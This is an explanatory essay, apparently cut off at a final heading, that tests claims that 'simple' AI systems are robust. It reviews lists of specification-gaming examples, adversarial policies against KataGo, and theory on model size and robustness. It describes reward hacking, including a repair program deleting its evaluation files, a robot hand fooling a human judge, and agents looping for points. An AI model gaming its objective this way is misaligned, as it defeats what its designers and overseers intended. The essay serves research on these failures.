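# Small models, short objectives, narrow tasks and large training sets: which of them the evidence on AI robustness tests

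## What does "simple" mean when people say simple AI systems are robust?

It is a common belief that simple AI systems are robust, meaning that they keep working correctly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions where elaborate systems fail. "Simple" can mean at least four things here. It can mean that the model is small, because a system with few internal numbers would have little room for hidden faults. It can mean that the objective is short, because a one-line goal would leave little to get wrong. It can mean that the task is narrow, because the system would face few kinds of situation in which it could fail. Finally, some people have in mind systems that learned from a great many examples. A huge data set isn't simple, but narrow, well-defined tasks often come with plentiful data, so it is easy to credit the narrow task with the effect of the data.

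The opposite belief, that simple systems are easy to game, is ambiguous in the same way, though people who hold it usually mean systems with short objectives. Any one of the four readings could be true while the other three are false.

### How a system learns

A machine-learning system contains a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Many models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of small arithmetic units. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to improve a score. In supervised learning, the score measures how well the model's outputs match the right answers in labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, without being given the right answers, and receives a reward, a number that rates what happened. Training then shifts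 the agent's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose actions, towards whatever brought more reward.

When designers cannot write the reward as a formula, they can train a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's outputs, and use those scores as the first model's training objective. The reward model is also learned and may have its own faults. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) warns that a neural network that infers rewards could contain regions of high reward that don't correspond to any reasonable real-world goal.

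"More data" means different things in the two kinds of learning. A spam filter's emails exist before training starts, so an experimenter can double their number and hold the number of adjustment steps fixed. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its data by acting while training continues to adjust it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how the Go program KataGo played 4.2 million games against itself, which yielded about 241 million training samples. Training updated the network as samples arrived, and a new network began generating the games once it had won at least 100 of 200 test games. More samples in such a run usually also mean more optimisation, or more steps spent increasing the score. The distinction matters because extra data may fill a gap in experience, while extra optimisation of a flawed reward may only make the flaw show more. Wu also enlarged the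 network in stages during the run, so KataGo's later versions differ from its earlier ones in size, data and optimisation all at once.

### Four properties

Model size is the number of trainable parameters, which is easy to confuse with the amount of computation a model needs. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn. One network of roughly 600,000 parameters took fifty times as long as the table to produce its advice. The researchers then divided the job among 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each. The total number of parameters stayed about the same, but the running time fell to 0.97 of the table's, because only one small network runs in any given situation. The amount of computation can also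 change while size stays fixed, as when a Go program looks further ahead before each move. A model can be too small for its job. A linear formula that Julian and colleagues fitted to the same table had a typical error of 17.9, about the standard deviation of the table's values, so it was hardly better than always answering with the average.

A short objective is a goal or score that someone can write down briefly, whether or not it captures what the designer wants. Counting the terms in the formula, or the lines of code that compute the reward, measures its length only roughly, because brevity depends on what the writer can take for granted. In remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that image classification has "a very simple objective", to match the original label, and that some 9,000 papers in ten years had nonetheless made very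 limited progress on defending it. That objective is short because the labels already contain a human judgement about every picture.

A short objective can still be the wrong one, though people often mistake shortness for correctness. The proxy objective is the score that training raises, and the true objective is what the designer wants. In Go the two coincide, at least at the level of the rules, because training rewards winning and the designer wants the system to win. The points in a video game can be just as easy to write down but reward behavior the designer doesn't want.

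Task breadth is how many different kinds of situation and action the system must handle. One can estimate it by listing the inputs, their ranges and the available actions. The aircraft system is narrow because it takes in seven quantities, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice. A narrow task can still be hard. Go has one board and essentially one kind of move, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible states and call optimal play intractable. A narrow task can also be long. A game of Go can run to hundreds of moves, while a general-purpose assistant may answer a question on any subject in one reply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, thought Go a favourable place to look for robustness partly because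 the rules leave an attacker few legal moves, which is a reason based on the game's narrowness and not its difficulty.

Training-set size is the number of examples, tokens (words or fragments of words) or environment steps used in training. These units have no fixed conversion rate, so a count of emails cannot be compared directly with a count of board positions. Size is different from data coverage, which is how much of the range of situations met in use appears in the training data. By September 2026 the KataGo project's public training run had gathered over five billion rows of data. Most of this comes from the program playing itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The aircraft table has far fewer entries, 120 million combinations of inputs, but they form a grid across the whole range of the seven quantities.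 The grid still leaves gaps between its points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used mathematical proof to check a slightly different version of the 45 networks and found an input at which one of them disagreed with the table.

### Four outcomes

Adversarial robustness means behaving correctly on inputs that an opponent chooses in order to cause errors. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measures the lack of it by the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. It excludes examples that the model got wrong before the attack, because counting them would treat incompetence as vulnerability.

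Robustness to distribution shift means continuing to behave correctly when conditions differ from those in training but no attacker chose the difference, as when a camera lens gets dirty or customers start to phrase their requests differently. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also counts changes that an attacker induces as distribution shift. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) calls a model robust if it performs about equally in training and testing, even if it performs very badly in both. This second usage fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "robust", since a model that is always wrong has no correct behaviour to keep.

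One way to allow for different starting points is to measure "effective robustness", which *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines as acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies before and after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy expected after the shift from an ordinary model with the same initial accuracy. If models that begin at 90% usually fall to 75%, one that falls only to 80% has an effective robustness of five points. The same overview cites 2019 work that found that robustness to common perturbations and robustness to attack are independent, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

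Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The usual example is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the course. DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for hitting targets had changed which policy was optimal. The agent therefore made no mistake by the score it was trained on, and a better learning method would not have helped. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking more exactly as pursuing a proxy that suits one range of behaviour and, as a result, doing worse on the true objective outside that range. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the training objective is correct, but the agent competently pursues the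 wrong goal in new situations. For example, a game-playing agent that always found its coin at the end of the level later ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere.

Consistency is giving the same result when the same task is repeated, whether or not the result is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the success rate p, and averaging over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

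A system can do well on one of these outcomes and fail another, as the Go program KataGo shows. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against a version that played without look-ahead. If one treats the match as a single repeated task, Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives that version a perfect 1 for consistency because it lost every time, although it completely failed the match as a test of adversarial robustness. The losses were not specification gaming, because KataGo's objective was to win.

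### Five systems on the four properties

The table below compares five systems on the four properties. A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email and compares the total with a threshold. Its figures are typical orders of magnitude for that design. The aircraft figures come from Julian and colleagues. The Go figures are for Wu's 2019 run, with the parameter count calculated from the network's layer sizes. The last row covers the Pythia family of language models, which Howe and colleagues adapted to classify text.

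| System | Model size | Objective | Task breadth | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spam filter | Thousands of parameters or more | Short: match human labels | Narrow: one yes-or-no decision | Thousands of emails or more |
| Aircraft-collision networks | 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each | Short: copy a table of scores | Narrow: seven inputs, five pieces of advice | 120 million grid points |
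| Go program (KataGo) | Roughly 24 million parameters | Short and correct: win, plus helper predictions in training | Narrow but very hard | 241 million samples from 4.2 million games |
| Boat-racing agent | OpenAI gives no figure | Short but wrong: points for hitting targets | Narrow: one game | OpenAI gives no figure |
| Language model as classifier | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters | Short: match human labels, after general training on text | Narrow in use, broad in its earlier training | About 300 billion tokens, then 20,000 labelled examples |

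All five systems have short objectives and narrow tasks, at least in use, so any of them could be called simple on that ground. Their sizes range from thousands of parameters to billions. The aircraft networks only have to copy a table, but that table contains the designers' trade-offs between avoiding collisions and limiting disruptive alerts. The language model has two training sets of very different sizes, so saying that it learned from "little data" or "a lot of data" is meaningless without specifying which set.

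### Confounded comparisons

If the language model turned out to be easier to fool than the linear filter, the cause could be its size, its earlier training on general text, or the way it reads a message as a sequence rather than a bag of words. The comparison is confounded, meaning that two or more properties change together, so nobody can attribute the effect to one of them.

In published experiments, too, it can be hard to separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training. Howe and colleagues found that robustness differed less between large and small models in the Qwen2.5 family than in Pythia. But the Qwen2.5 models they tested span a narrower range of sizes, were trained on 18 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and went through several further stages of training. The researchers attribute part of the effect to the narrower range and suspect that the larger data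 set also contributed. These explanations are reasonable, but comparing the two families can't show whether they are right. Comparisons within Pythia isolate the effect of size better, because its models were trained on the same text and differ mainly in size.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that one small, heavily optimised Go network "might be fragile" when behind or in unfamiliar situations. The network is small, but it also appears to have been tuned to beat superhuman opponents, so either its size or its tuning could explain any fragility.

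The choice of test can also confound a comparison. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that an apparent difference between agents may be an interaction between an agent and particular tasks, in which case a different sample of tasks could reverse the ranking. Experimenters can guard against much of this by changing one property while holding the others fixed, or by testing combinations of settings in a factorial design, which also shows whether the effect of one property depends on another.

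## What do the well-known lists of gaming examples vary?

The boat that circled a lagoon is one of dozens of stories about AI systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. Two collections hold most of the famous ones. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list called *Specification Gaming Examples* in 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms copy candidate solutions with random changes, score each copy, and make the next generation mostly from the high scorers. The candidates can be neural networks, robot bodies, computer programs or the wiring of a chip.

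Both collections show that gaming can happen in a wide range of settings. They are much weaker evidence about which kind of simplicity makes gaming more likely, because every entry was chosen for its outcome and few include a comparison.

### How the entries got there

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had run the experiments supplied first-hand accounts and became co-authors. The editors sorted the anecdotes into four groups: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, searches that exploited a bug in software or hardware, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble biology. The last two groups, which make up a good part of the collection, aren't about gaming.

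Krakovna built her list by merging several earlier ones, and she takes new entries through an online form. Her introduction (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*) restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put the number of examples at around 60, and a 2024 copy of the list has 62, with sources dating from 1983 to 2021. The list has columns for each example's title, short description, video, authors, original source and the person who passed it on, but none for the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of runs or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Most of the sources are papers, but one is a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and another is a comment on the forum Hacker News.

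The two collections also overlap, so they don't corroborate each other as two independent surveys would. Fourteen of the 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues, and at least three others (an evolved circuit and two exploits in the game Q*bert) appear in both.

Neither Krakovna nor Lehman and colleagues set out to measure how common gaming is. Krakovna introduces her list as a resource for safety research and discussion, and the 2020 article uses it to show how many different ways an agent can game an objective. Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories that researchers had passed on by word of mouth, to persuade biologists that digital evolution is a real source of surprise, and to warn practitioners that they overestimate how well their scores capture their aims. A collection of striking cases suits all of these purposes, but problems arise when other people cite it as evidence that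 simple systems are easier to game than complicated ones.

### Twelve entries on the four properties

The table classifies twelve entries by the four properties and by the source of the exploit. "No figure" means the collections don't give the model's size. Some entries have no model in the usual sense, because the algorithm changed a program or a chip directly. Many entries have no fixed training set, because the system produced its own experience by acting or the algorithm tried candidates and scored them.

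| Entry | Model size | Objective | Task breadth | Training set | Source of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | No figure | Short: points for hitting targets | Narrow: one game | Own experience | Wrong score |
| Lego arm that flips a brick | No figure | Short part of a longer reward: height of a brick | Narrow: one arm, two bricks | Own experience, under 10 million steps | Wrong score |
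| Program repairer that outputs an empty list | No model: it edits code | Short: number of tests passed | Narrow: one sorting program | None, only tests | Wrong score |
| Program repairer that deletes files | No model: it edits code | Short: match the stored output | Narrow: one program | None, only target outputs | Evaluation files |
| Evolved circuit | No model: wiring of one chip | Short: tell two signals apart | Narrow: two signals | None, 5,000 generations of tests | Quirks of the chip |
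| Q*bert, nearly a million points | No figure | Short: game score | Narrow: one game | Own experience | Bug in the game |
| Hide-and-seek | No figure | Short: stay hidden, or find the hiders | Fairly narrow: one game with movable objects | Own experience | Simulator physics |
| Creatures that fall over | Small network plus a body | Short: average ground speed | Narrow: move across land | Own experience | Wrong score |
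| Overlapping carbon atoms | No model: positions of atoms | Short: lowest energy | Narrow: one element | None | Simulator physics |
| Mushroom eaters | Tiny: almost no connections | Short: eat food, avoid poison | Narrow: eat or don't eat | Items in alternating order | Pattern in the data |
| Robot hand that pretends to grasp | No figure | Learned from human judgements | Narrow: grasp one object | Own experience plus human feedback | Learned reward model |
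| Text generator | Language model, no figure | Learned reward plus a penalty, signs reversed | Broader: write text | No figure | Bug in the training code |

The plainest case of a wrong score comes from GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. It had to fix a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

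The boat's score was wrong for a subtler reason. Krakovna and colleagues trace its behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer chooses a measure of progress, Φ, and each move from state s to state s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), ignoring any discount on later rewards. The agent then loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward, so a loop earns nothing. The boat, however, earned reward from the same targets on every lap. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998, also on Krakovna's list, had a similar flaw in its reward. It earned reward for approaching its goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

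The Lego entry leaves out much of its source. In the list's version, a robot arm meant to stack a red brick on a blue one instead flips the red brick over, because the reward depends on the height of the brick's bottom face. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) mentions the incident in one clause. The reward for grasping, an intermediate step worth 0.25 against 1 for a finished stack, used the wrong reference point on the brick. The flipping was one of several failures the team met while drafting the reward, and the finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Someone who had read only the list could easily think the flipping was the project's outcome.

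In several other entries the score was reasonable but another part of the setup was faulty. In GenProg's second exploit, the score compared a program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its peers. A count of perfect scores would have shown many apparent successes, all due to a single deletion. In Q*bert, an agent found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the second level and kept awarding points, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The hide-and-seek agents found several faults in their simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders, and hiders pushed ramps out of the play area so that seekers couldn't use them.

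Whether such a case counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an Atari game is meant to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, exploiting a loophole is a good sign. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is even harder to classify. He evolved the wiring of a chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit relied on peculiarities of that particular chip, and it got worse when he disabled parts that seemed to be disconnected. Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming, but Lehman and colleagues class it as an unexpected yet valid solution because it did the job Thompson had set. It worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, so it lacked robustness to distribution shift.

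Seven of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy involve a learned reward. In one, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to a human judge to have grasped it. In another, a robot had to push an object onto a marker, and its reward was the output of a classifier trained on images of the desired result. The robot found a strange arm position that the classifier rated as certain success, though the object wasn't on the marker. The classifier's training data had not included negative examples of that kind. The failure therefore came from a gap in the reward model's data, and may have had nothing to do with the amount or variety of the robot's own experience.

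The text generator is the copy's only entry about a language model, although later versions of the list contain more. Its designers trained it with a learned reward and a penalty meant to keep its writing close to natural language. A programming mistake reversed the sign of both. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced nonsense, but with both reversed the model wrote fluent, obscene text. The mistake trained the model toward the opposite of the intended goal, so the model didn't find a loophole in any interesting sense.

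Ten of the twelve entries in the table have short objectives, if one counts the Lego arm's grasping reward on its own, and all but the text generator have narrow tasks. Four have no trainable model, and two have very small networks. Hardly any have a fixed training set whose size someone could have changed. Because these properties occur together, the examples fit the claim that short objectives lead to gaming as well as they fit the claim that small models or narrow tasks do.

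The lists do refute the claim that a simple system, meaning a small model with a short objective and a narrow task, will always do what its designer intended. The networks in the mushroom experiment had almost no connections, a short objective and a single yes-or-no decision to make, yet they scored well without learning which items were poisonous.

### Why the lists give no rate

An experiment enters Krakovna's list only if gaming occurred. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, and it makes a comparison of rates impossible however long the list grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 60 recorded cases involved small models and 10 involved large ones. It would be tempting to conclude that small models are easier to game. But if researchers ran five times as many experiments with small models as with large ones, both kinds gamed their objectives equally often. If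 they ran twenty times as many, large models did so four times as often. The relation is

(rate for small ÷ rate for large) = (cases for small ÷ cases for large) ÷ (experiments with small ÷ experiments with large).

The lists could at best supply the first ratio on the right-hand side. Nobody knows the second, because no one has counted the experiments that ended without gaming. For much of the period the lists cover, small models and narrow tasks were most of what researchers could run, so most entries would probably involve them even if they were no easier to game.

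The formula also assumes that people report every kind of case equally often, and they probably don't. A case with a short objective makes a good story because anyone can see at once what went wrong, as when an empty list passes a test for sorted order. A flaw in a long reward with many terms takes a page to explain and may go unnoticed. Short objectives would then be over-represented in the lists for reasons unrelated to how often systems exploit them.

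Missing reports also bias the lists in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so many incidents of gaming are never published. They conclude from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprise in digital evolution is common. They may well be right, and as practitioners they have seen many more experiments than they describe. But 90 submissions from an unknown number of experiments can't establish a frequency, and they suggest surveying practitioners next.

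Krakovna and colleagues also argue that correct objectives matter more as learning algorithms improve, since a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. The argument is plausible, but the list doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare stronger and weaker learners on the same flawed objective. Later controlled studies of gaming do make that comparison.

### Entries with a comparison inside them

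A few of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection do contain a comparison, because the experimenter repaired a flaw and ran the search again. The mushroom experiment is the clearest example. The researchers wanted networks that would learn during their lifetimes which items were edible, but they had presented food and poison in strict alternation. The evolved networks reversed their last response each time, whatever the item was. When the researchers randomised the order, the trick stopped working. The reward hadn't changed, so the exploit had come from poor data coverage rather than from the reward's short formula. The training sequences had contained only one of the many orders in which items could appear.

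Other repairs replaced one exploit with another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well while standing still. He then scored them by how far the block that had started nearest the ground rose above it. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, improving the score almost tenfold without jumping. Each score can be stated in one sentence, and both could be gamed. Comparing them shows that what a score measures determines which exploit works, but gives no evidence about the effect of an objective's length, because the two are about equally short.

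Something similar happened when William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put every atom at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this, but the next run produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

Charles Ofria made three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, changing the test each time but keeping the organisms and the basic aim the same. His system first tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that survived by stopping copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms that spread next performed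 the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. His third attempt succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

One rerun changed the minimum size of a simulated robot's body, which is a different measure from a model's number of trainable parameters. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step from the number of cells in the robot's body. With few cells the step was long, so the robot could sink into the floor before the simulator detected it, and the force that pushed it out again drove it along the ground. Small bodies therefore had an advantage. For the rerun, the researchers raised the minimum body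 size, increased the damping at ground contact and adjusted the time step all at once, so the results don't show which change mattered.

These reruns are better evidence than the other entries, because the search method and the task stayed roughly constant while the score, the data or the simulator changed. They link particular flaws to particular exploits, and they show that one repair is only sometimes enough. But they still come from a collection of memorable stories, and they rarely include the number of runs that involved gaming before and after the repair.

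Among these examples, only Popov and colleagues varied the length of the objective and measured the result. They trained the Lego arm on the same stacking task with four rewards, using ten agents for each. The shortest reward was given only for a finished stack, and the agents learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack. With an added reward for grasping, they learned to grasp, but slowly, and another reward for reaching the brick sped this up. They solved the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second.

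Agents trained on the longer rewards failed in other ways besides flipping the brick. Some gripped it in a way that made stacking impossible, and others held on to it because letting go would have lost them the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The shortest reward could not have caused any of these failures, because agents received it only for stacking the brick. Agents later learned the task from that reward alone, within a million steps, when the researchers started the arm at various points along successful attempts. However, the experiment measured how well the agents learned to stack, and Popov and colleagues do not report how many bricks were flipped under any of the four rewards.

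## Are small models harder to fool than large ones?

Experimenters can change a model's size while keeping its task and training data the same, which makes size easier to study than most of the properties in the gaming collections. The best-known theoretical result on the question favors large models. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model needs a great many parameters to fit its training data without becoming very sensitive to small changes in its input. This contradicts the usual argument for small models, which is that fewer parameters leave less room for hidden faults. Experiments support the theoretical result only in part. Larger models resist some attacks better on some tasks, and differences in training can matter more than size.

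### A minimum size for smooth models

One measure of a model's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output changes as its input moves. Formally, it is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where f is the model and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.9 and flags anything above 0.5. If L is 2, an attacker has to move the email's numerical representation by at least 0.2 to get it past the filter. If L is 20, a move of 0.02 might be enough. A small constant therefore guarantees a margin of safety. A large one is only a warning, because the steep stretch may lie where no real input falls.

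Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant. Take a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each described by d numbers. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, L is at least of the order of

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where σ² is the amount of noise in the labels and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ². Fitting n examples at all takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them while L stays constant takes roughly nd, or d times as many.

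The law holds under three conditions. First, the model's training error must be below the noise level. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and one in ten is wrong at random. Without memorising individual labels, the best a model can do is predict 0.8 or −0.8, which leaves an average squared error of 0.36. If its training error is clearly lower than that, it has memorised some of the wrong labels. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might fit the data perfectly, in which case the law could not hold.

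The second condition, isoperimetry, concerns how the inputs are distributed. It requires every smooth function to stay close to its average on almost all inputs:

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

Here E[f] is the function's average output, t is any distance from that average, and c is a constant. This condition holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for high-dimensional bell curves, and for mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.

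The third condition is that the parameters are bounded and that a small change to them changes the function only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks if their parameters can be arbitrarily large.

The proof works by counting functions. In the simplest case, the labels are random and the model must match all of them exactly. A smooth function fixed before anyone draws the data stays near its average almost everywhere, so it takes at least one of the values +1 and −1 with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). A good share of the examples carry that label, so the function matches all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). But a model can represent many functions, and any of them might fit by luck. Rounding its p bounded parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) functions, so the chance that at least one fits is at most about exp(p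 − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). For approximate fits, the full proof replaces exact matching with the function's correlation with the label noise.

About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. A model can store every training input with its label, n(d + 1) numbers in all, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each input. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so a new input would almost always fall outside every bump and receive an output of zero. The model would be smooth and fit its training data perfectly but be useless on new inputs, so the law guarantees little about a model in use.

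Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law. In distillation, a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs, and Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. The law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Many small models never get below that level because they lack the parameters to memorise many mistakes, so the law doesn't constrain how smooth they are.

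### How well the law fits handwritten digits

To check whether the law gives sensible numbers, Bubeck and Sellke used earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. In those experiments, Madry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to resist attack and measured their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them slightly. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, which is chance for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

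If d is the number of pixels, the law requires about 47 million parameters (60,000 images × 784 pixels), far more than the networks needed. But neighbouring pixels in a digit vary together, so the images have fewer effective dimensions than pixels. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters, which overlaps the upper part of the observed range. The classical rule of one parameter per example predicts only tens of thousands.

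Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative" for several reasons. Nobody knows the right effective dimension or the noise level. Two published estimates put the dimension slightly above 10, and Bubeck and Sellke take the noise level to be the few per cent of errors that good models still make. The law relates the Lipschitz constant to error on the training images, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new, attacked ones. The law also uses straight-line distance, while the experiments limited how much any single pixel could change. Even without these problems, the test would be weak, because the prediction spans a factor of ten and the observed sizes a factor of fifteen, so some overlap was likely.

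The same reasoning depends even more on the choice of dimension when applied to ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in each image, and estimate that a robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so they raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist simply because the networks were too small. However, one of the estimates they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With that figure, 560 million parameters would be enough, and networks of that size already existed. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

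### Why more data can count against a small model

The bound rises with the number of examples (n) and falls with the number of parameters (p). If the effective dimension (d) is 50, √(nd/p) is 1 for a network with 3 million parameters and 60,000 examples. Cutting the network to 750,000 parameters doubles that value, as does increasing the data to 240,000 examples, and doing both quadruples it. Under the law's conditions, then, being small and learning from a lot of data conflict as reasons to expect a system to be robust, because more data requires more parameters to keep the bound from rising.

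The extra data cause trouble here because they add noise for the model to memorise. A model that learns the general pattern without memorising the noise avoids the problem. Other theoretical work, on how many examples robust learning needs, gives a reason to want more data.

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that condition and assumed only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Smooth functions then need not stay as close to their averages, and the lower bound falls to the order of √(n/p). Roughly n parameters might therefore be enough for a smooth fit, though a lower bound can't prove that they are. Wu and colleagues think this agrees better with practice, where models with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, and 10 million to 100 million parameters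 suffice for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that at least 10 billion are needed. The two theorems are still consistent, because the weaker bound covers every bounded distribution and the stronger one covers only a special class.

Their second result is a lower bound on L that holds however many parameters a model has. To fit the data below the noise level, a model must have an L at least of the order of n^(1/d). As examples accumulate in a bounded space, inputs with conflicting labels end up so close together that any function that fits both must be steep between them. The bound grows slowly in high dimensions; with 15 dimensions, the training set must grow about 33,000-fold (2¹⁵) to double it. When there are far too many examples for the dimension, Wu and colleagues suggest using fewer examples or padding the inputs with extra dimensions. They also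 stress that a large model is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one.

Neither theorem says how a model will do on new inputs that someone has attacked. Bubeck and Sellke left that as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up. Suppose a model's average squared error on its training data is R, and an attacker can move any input by a distance ρ. They prove that the model's expected loss on new attacked inputs exceeds its loss on attacked training inputs by at least

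σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

If the noise σ² is 0.04, the training error is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. A smooth model that has memorised noise can therefore look more robust in training than it will be in use.

When More and colleagues consider all smooth functions together, they recover the n^(1/d) bound. When they consider only functions with small error under attack, the bound also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Neither result depends on the number of parameters. They write that the number of parameters would appear only with an added assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry, although Wu and colleagues' √(n/p) bound includes it without such an assumption. The theory implies a need for nd parameters, instead of n, only for isoperimetric data. More and colleagues ran no experiments, and their proofs cover squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained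 with a different loss.

### Changing the size of image classifiers

The most common way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked inputs. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) used this method to train 320 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the strength of the training attacks, the length of training, and whether the networks saw an extra million synthetic images.

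The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. Longer training and stronger attacks also use more computation, so the exponent doesn't measure the effect of model size alone.

The effect of model size also seemed to depend on the data. Without the synthetic images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss function and on whether the researchers averaged the parameters over the course of training. With the images, those choices mattered less and size mattered more. One would expect this if larger data sets need larger models, as the law of robustness implies. But Debenedetti and colleagues based their ranking of the causes on a statistical model fitted to their runs, and they present it as a hypothesis.

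### Changing the size of language models

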